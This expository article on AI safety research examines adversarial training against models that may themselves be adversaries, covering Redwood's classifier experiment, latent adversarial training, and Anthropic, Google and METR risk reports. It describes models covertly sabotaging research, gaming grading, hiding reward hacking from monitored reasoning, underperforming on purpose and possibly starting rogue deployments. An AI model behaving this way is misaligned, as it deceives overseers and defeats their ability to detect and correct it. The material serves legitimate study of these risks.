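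Some models have behaved like clumsy adversaries in tests. Researchers at Anthropic describe transcripts from 2026 in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the newer model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

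### An adversary that training can change

Training a spam filter changes only the defence, because the filter's parameters θ do not affect what spammers want. When the model being trained is the possible adversary, θ also determines the adversary's aims and skill. The developer can therefore try to train away hostile aims, which is not an option against a spammer. But if those aims remain, training that makes the model more useful also makes it a more capable adversary.

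The developer's main evidence about those aims is how the model behaves in tests. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model with hostile aims can also pass if it is skilled enough to behave well until it matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have hostile aims, and that a test catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones.

| | No hostile aims | Hostile and clumsy | Hostile and skilled |
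|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Passed the test | 900 | 8 | 18 |

The share of models with hostile aims falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the share that are both hostile and skilled falls only from 2.0% to 1.9%. A skilled model also has more reason to fake good behaviour than most human attackers, because copies of it may handle millions of tasks.

The acceptable number of failures also falls. The worst-case objective still averages over inputs, so a few failures barely affect the score. But if one failure could be catastrophic, the developer cares about the chance of any failure across all uses. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 million uses, the failure rate has to be below about one in 10 billion. Supporting that rate with random checks would take about 30 billion clean results in a row, and even those would not detect a model that waits for a situation the checks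 never include.

Shlegeris points out that the rarity of a disaster isn't reassuring when something is searching for it, but this applies to the model being trained only if the model is searching. A developer who can't tell whether it is must decide how much to give up for protection against an adversary that may not exist.

### Redwood's attempt to remove almost every failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a model that would almost never fail in one particular way. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model had to add a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing an injury to any character. A second model, a classifier, scored each proposed sentence and rejected those it rated too likely to contain an injury.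 A "catastrophic failure" was a sentence that introduced an injury and was still accepted by the classifier.

There was no perturbation set in the usual sense, since attackers could write any story they liked. There was also no automatic way to tell whether a passage described an injury, so people did most of the attacking and all of the labelling. The work went as follows:

1. Train a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly free of injuries, from a collection of fan fiction.
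2. Pay contractors to write injurious passages that the classifier scores as less than 5% likely to be injurious.
3. Have GPT-3, a language model, paraphrase these passages, and keep the paraphrases that also fool the classifier.
4. Give the contractors a tool that highlights the words with the most influence on the score and suggests replacements, ranked by how far they lower it.

After each round of attacks, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one fan-fiction passage for every attack they added, so a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data.

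The tool in step 4 uses the gradient to find the influential words, so a person using it acts somewhat more like a maximiser. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure.

| Classifier attacked | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on attacks therefore roughly doubled the effort needed to cause a failure. It made no visible difference on 100,033 ordinary passages. Every classifier, including the baseline, missed two or three of the 2,447 passages that contained injuries. An average-case test of this size can't distinguish classifiers that differ twofold in the effort needed to make them fail.

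All four classifiers did well on ordinary passages because the researchers set a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. These rejections did little harm, because the story generator could try again and people who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences had almost no preference between them. But a chatbot would be much less popular if it refused a quarter of harmless requests.

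The results are modest compared with the original goal. A rate of two misses per 100,000 passages would mean about 2,000 misses in 100 million. If contractors earned $30 an hour, the cost of finding a failure by attacking the model rose from $6.50 to $13. Redwood later added a note to its announcement, reproduced by TYPE III AUDIO, calling the tone "overly positive" given the weak results.

The remaining failures did seem milder. In a small sample from the baseline, the worst failure was a dialogue revealing that a character had only one hand left. The worst in a similar sample from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But when Redwood's own researchers used the tool, they found failures with more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. A developer who relied on the contractors' results would have underestimated how badly the classifier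 could fail and assumed too weak an attacker.

### Searching for failures inside the model

Redwood's contractors could write any passage they could think of, but some failures may depend on an input that no developer can write. For example, a model might behave well until it reads a message validly signed with a digital key that its developers don't hold. They can describe this message but can't produce it. More realistically, a model might misbehave only on inputs that show conclusively that it is no longer being tested. The post *Latent Adversarial Training* gives this as a reason to go beyond ordinary adversarial training, since a model may behave well in training because it detects that it is being trained.

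Relaxed adversarial training lets the attacker submit a description of an input, such as "an input that contains X", instead of an actual input. The developer then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Paul Christiano called these descriptions pseudo-inputs.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes two conditions that Christiano set for this to work. It must be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the attacker to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists. Allowing broader descriptions as pseudo-inputs can make the second condition easier to meet but the first harder. If the attacker could submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", finding a bad pseudo-input would be trivial, but no model could pass, because the description assumes the failure.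 The set of allowed descriptions needs limits for the same reason that the perturbation set S does.

Latent adversarial training is a more concrete version. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns one list of numbers into another. These lists are its internal, or latent, states. The method changes them directly, as if the model had read something that it hasn't. If f stands for the layers before the change and g for the layers after it, the developer adjusts θ to minimise

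E [ maximum over δ of length at most ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

This is the worst-case objective with δ applied to the network's internal states instead of its input. Because internal states vary smoothly, unlike text, an attack can follow the gradient instead of searching through combinations of words. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this advantage as the reason for using the method.

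Suppose a model misbehaves when an internal signal meaning "this is not a test" reaches 3, and no prompt that the developer can write raises it above 1. A search over prompts will never find the failure, but pushing the model's internal state a distance of 2 in the right direction will. The developer has to choose ε, the limit on the size of the push, without knowing that distance. A search over pushes will miss the failure if ε is too small. If ε is too large, the search will produce states that no real input could cause, and the model may lose accuracy by training on them.

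*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a version of this training in which each example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one. The attack takes 16 gradient steps to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, with changes of length up to 6 at four points in the network. The developer then updates the model to undo the effect, and repeats both steps for 500 updates.

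This version needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which a developer worried about unknown aims doesn't have. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes an untargeted version for unforeseen behaviour, in which the attack only pushes the model away from the desired answer. The paper itself used latent attacks to train models to answer consistently when a question is reworded, which raised their worst-case scores by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

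*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) tested an average-case counterpart by adding random changes to a safety-trained model's internal states, and found that even these could make the model give unsafe answers. To counter this, the paper trained the model for 20 steps on randomly changed states, then blended the result with the original model to preserve its general abilities.

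Random changes can find broad weaknesses like these, but they would probably miss the signal in the example. In Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, the internal state at each word is a list of 4,096 numbers. A random push of length 6 typically moves that state by 6/√4,096, or about 0.09, along any one direction, far short of the 2 needed to reach the failure. Robey and colleagues' results depend on the same gap between random and chosen changes.

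*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined the method's effect on Llama 2 7B. Earlier work had shown that an attacker with access to a model's internal states can stop it from refusing harmful requests by removing one direction from those states. After latent adversarial training, the model resisted this attack better when the direction came from a different model. But the training had also concentrated refusal into fewer directions, which made the model more vulnerable to a white-box attacker who computed the direction from the model itself.

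*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that training on a model's internal states may change its behaviour more persistently, because those states represent concepts more abstractly than words do. It applies the method to statements from a personality questionnaire, with attacks that push the model towards agreeing with undesirable ones. It is unclear whether this would remove a hidden aim, because a personality test measures what a model agrees with, and a skilled adversary would know which answers its developers prefer.

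### When training hides a failure instead of removing it

All of these methods find failures and train against them. The main objection is that such training can teach a model to hide its failures. A developer can only penalise a failure that they notice, so the expected penalty is proportional to

probability of a failure × probability that the developer notices it

Training can lower this product through either factor, and nothing in the objective favours the one the developer wants.

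In the example of 1,000 models, the test caught 74. Suppose the developer retrains these until they pass, and half lose their hostile aims while the other half learn to hide them. The number of hostile models falls from 100 to 63, but the number skilled at passing tests rises from 20 to 55. If the developer had discarded the 74 models instead, only 18 hostile models with that skill would be left. But discarding a model is expensive, and a developer who starts again without knowing what went wrong may get the same result.

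In October 2026, Google published an example from an actual training run. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached a result. In the run that Dragan and Popa describe, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

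The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used words related to hacking, fell by 61%, while its solutions showed 26% more of the traits associated with shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

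If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those traits, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total rose 26%. One who counted suspicious words would have seen an even larger drop.

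Google also looked at a comparable run in which the written reasoning was not graded. The model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

A model's silence about its shortcuts is weak evidence of deliberate concealment, because training can produce that silence without the model planning to deceive anyone. If a model writes that it will copy the expected answer and is then penalized, training makes it less likely to write that sentence. If it copies the answer without writing the sentence, it may avoid the penalty, and training then makes silent copying more likely.

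A model can also leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning when nobody has penalised honesty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment that added a common training term to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. With this term, the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly. Models trained without the term behaved badly outside the task more often, so misleading reasoning wasn't a reliable sign of worse aims.

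An experiment to show intent would have to vary what the model believes. A model is responding to the reader if it mentions its shortcuts when it thinks nobody will read its reasoning but omits them when it thinks a grader will, or if it denies a shortcut when asked about it directly. The published figures don't cover either case. The immediate loss to a developer who relies on reading the reasoning is the same whether the omission is habit or intent, but the difference matters for predicting what the model will do next. A habit of omitting certain words probably won't defeat a new detection method, while a model that wants to avoid detection may look for a way around it.

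Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have had similar problems. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure, among other subjects.

Training on failures doesn't always teach a model to hide them. In Redwood's experiment, attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of the final classifier's weaknesses were old and that training had missed them. Ziegler and colleagues also had people label every passage independently of the classifier, so it could lower its penalty only by getting more passages right. The risk of hidden failures is greatest when the developer relies on something the model produces to notice them.

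### A low risk that depends on limited ability

If tests can't establish that a model has no hostile aims, a developer can still argue that the model lacks the ability to do much harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues about both ability and aims, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

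In October, three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low for the models of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

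The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Based on examples left out of the public version, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

In the terms used for human attackers, this conclusion assumes a bounded adversary, one that might want to do harm but can't do enough of it to matter. That is a reasonable basis for judging a particular model at a particular time. But while poachers and phishers may stay careless for years, AI developers are working to make each new model more capable than the last, so the assumption will eventually stop holding for models.

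The date can arrive quickly. Defence A was better than defence B as long as λ, the attacker's rationality parameter, was below about 0.22. Suppose a model's λ starts at 0.1 and doubles with each new version. The first version would pick option 1 about 45% of the time. The second would pick it about 58% of the time, and A would still be slightly better. The third would pick it 79% of the time, making A's average loss 4.9 against B's 4. A developer who had tested only the first two versions would have found A better both times.

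METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on limited capabilities, in that case those of Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model. By the middle of 2026, such limits were already less reassuring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Starting one is far less serious than causing a catastrophe, but a more capable adversary could build on it.

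In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models speeding up AI development was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An argument from limited ability also requires a way to measure ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is rapid and increasingly hard to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer show how much better a new model is.

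Even a harder test would measure only what the model shows. A model with hostile aims could do badly on purpose, like the attacker who fakes mistakes so that the developer keeps defence A. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. After a sudden change, even careful measurements of one model may not usefully limit estimates of what its successor can do.
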